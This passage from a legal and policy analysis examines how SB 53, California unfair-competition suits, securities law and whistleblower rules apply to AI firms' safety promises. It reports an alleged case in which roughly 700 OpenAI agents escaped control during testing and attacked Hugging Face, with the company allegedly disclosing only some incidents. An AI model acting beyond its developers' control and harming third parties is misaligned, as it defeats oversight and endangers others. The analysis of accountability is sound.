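OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's drafters intended. But OpenAI published the clarification at launch, in a document about a single model, rather than amending the framework. If companies can do this, they can narrow a promise without giving the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change. Drafts of the framework, or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group from before the launch, would show whether staff had always understood the rule this way. The attorney general has the power to demand these records, which the Midas Project lacks, but he does not appear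 to have brought a case over the allegation.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California's first big case against an AI developer over loss of control relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint centres on the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

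Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Under this theory, he can compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what happened in its systems, and he does not need to find a breach of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

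The unfair-competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the state's other requests matter more. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

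Insiders could strengthen such a case, because the company holds most of the evidence. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. When Bonta announced a subpoena in October, his office also invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). An employee who knows which incidents the company left out can tell investigators what to request.

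Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI they cannot control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. The suit also shows a drawback of candour, since a company that openly admits a danger gives its opponents evidence that it knew.

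### Promises to investors

Anthropic's stock market listing creates possible liability for what it says about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it misstated an important fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A false claim that Anthropic had completed a safety test would therefore be riskier in its registration statement than in a blog post.

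Many safety statements are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. But the court said a company need not disclose every doubt, such as that of one junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues. By that reasoning, Anthropic would not have to tell investors about every staff objection. It would face greater legal risk if it left out that the people best placed to judge the danger had rejected its conclusion.

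This liability has serious gaps. If Anthropic's promise was genuine at the time of its registration statement, dropping the promise a year later does not make the statement false. Investors who sued over later statements would usually have to prove intent or recklessness. They would also have to show a financial loss, and dropping an expensive safeguard may raise the share price.

A stock market listing helps employees more directly. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. An Anthropic researcher who reasonably believed that a safety claim was deceiving investors could use this protection even if she was not a covered employee under SB 53. She would have to show how a risk to human life relates to the share price, but this could give her a better legal claim.

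### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove anything an outsider could check. It is much easier to prove that a company broke the promise "We will run this test on every model" than "We will assess models appropriately". SB 53 allows such vague wording, because a company could address all ten subjects without giving any numbers. An earlier draft of the bill required a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail", but the legislature replaced it with a framework describing how a company "approaches" various subjects.

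The companies' texts only partly support this argument, because the companies made some of their clearest moves towards weaker or vaguer wording before SB 53 became law in September 2025. Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety margin with an informal estimate in October 2024 and narrowed its security standard in May 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI published the framework whose wording it later called ambiguous. SB 53's penalties cannot explain those choices unless the companies already expected such a law.

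The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months after SB 53 took effect and said its new roadmap goals were not hard commitments, as the argument predicts. But it gave other reasons for the change, and in April it defined its AI research threshold more clearly. Companies seem to loosen promises mainly when keeping them becomes hard. Penalties probably add to the temptation to loosen them, and they make existing ambiguity more useful to companies, as OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project shows. The effect could be larger in Europe, where a fine might reach hundreds of millions of euros.

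Supporters of disclosure laws can argue that published reasons and protections for insiders make it harder for companies to retreat quietly from their commitments. Anthropic's February rewrite somewhat supports this, since the company explained the change publicly and critics were still citing it in the autumn. But a published explanation can omit a great deal, as Zhu's comparison of framework revisions showed. If a vague paragraph counts as a justification under SB 53, the 30-day rule will do little to prevent such omissions.

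False explanations are riskier when insiders can report them. Suppose the company in the example says it dropped X because a newer filter works better, and a covered employee has test results showing that the newer filter failed. She can report the misleading statement to the attorney general, and the company cannot lawfully punish her for it. If the company says only that it "updated its approach to safeguards", she has little to contradict. SB 53 therefore does more to deter lies and hidden breaches than to stop a company from openly weakening its framework.

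A regulator could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring companies to state thresholds that an outsider can test, and to list and explain every material change. New York's new office could try this through its rulemaking power. It will be harder to judge whether insiders make a difference, because SB 53 keeps their reports out of public records. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregate information each year about the reports his office has reviewed, which should give at least some indication whether covered employees are using the law.
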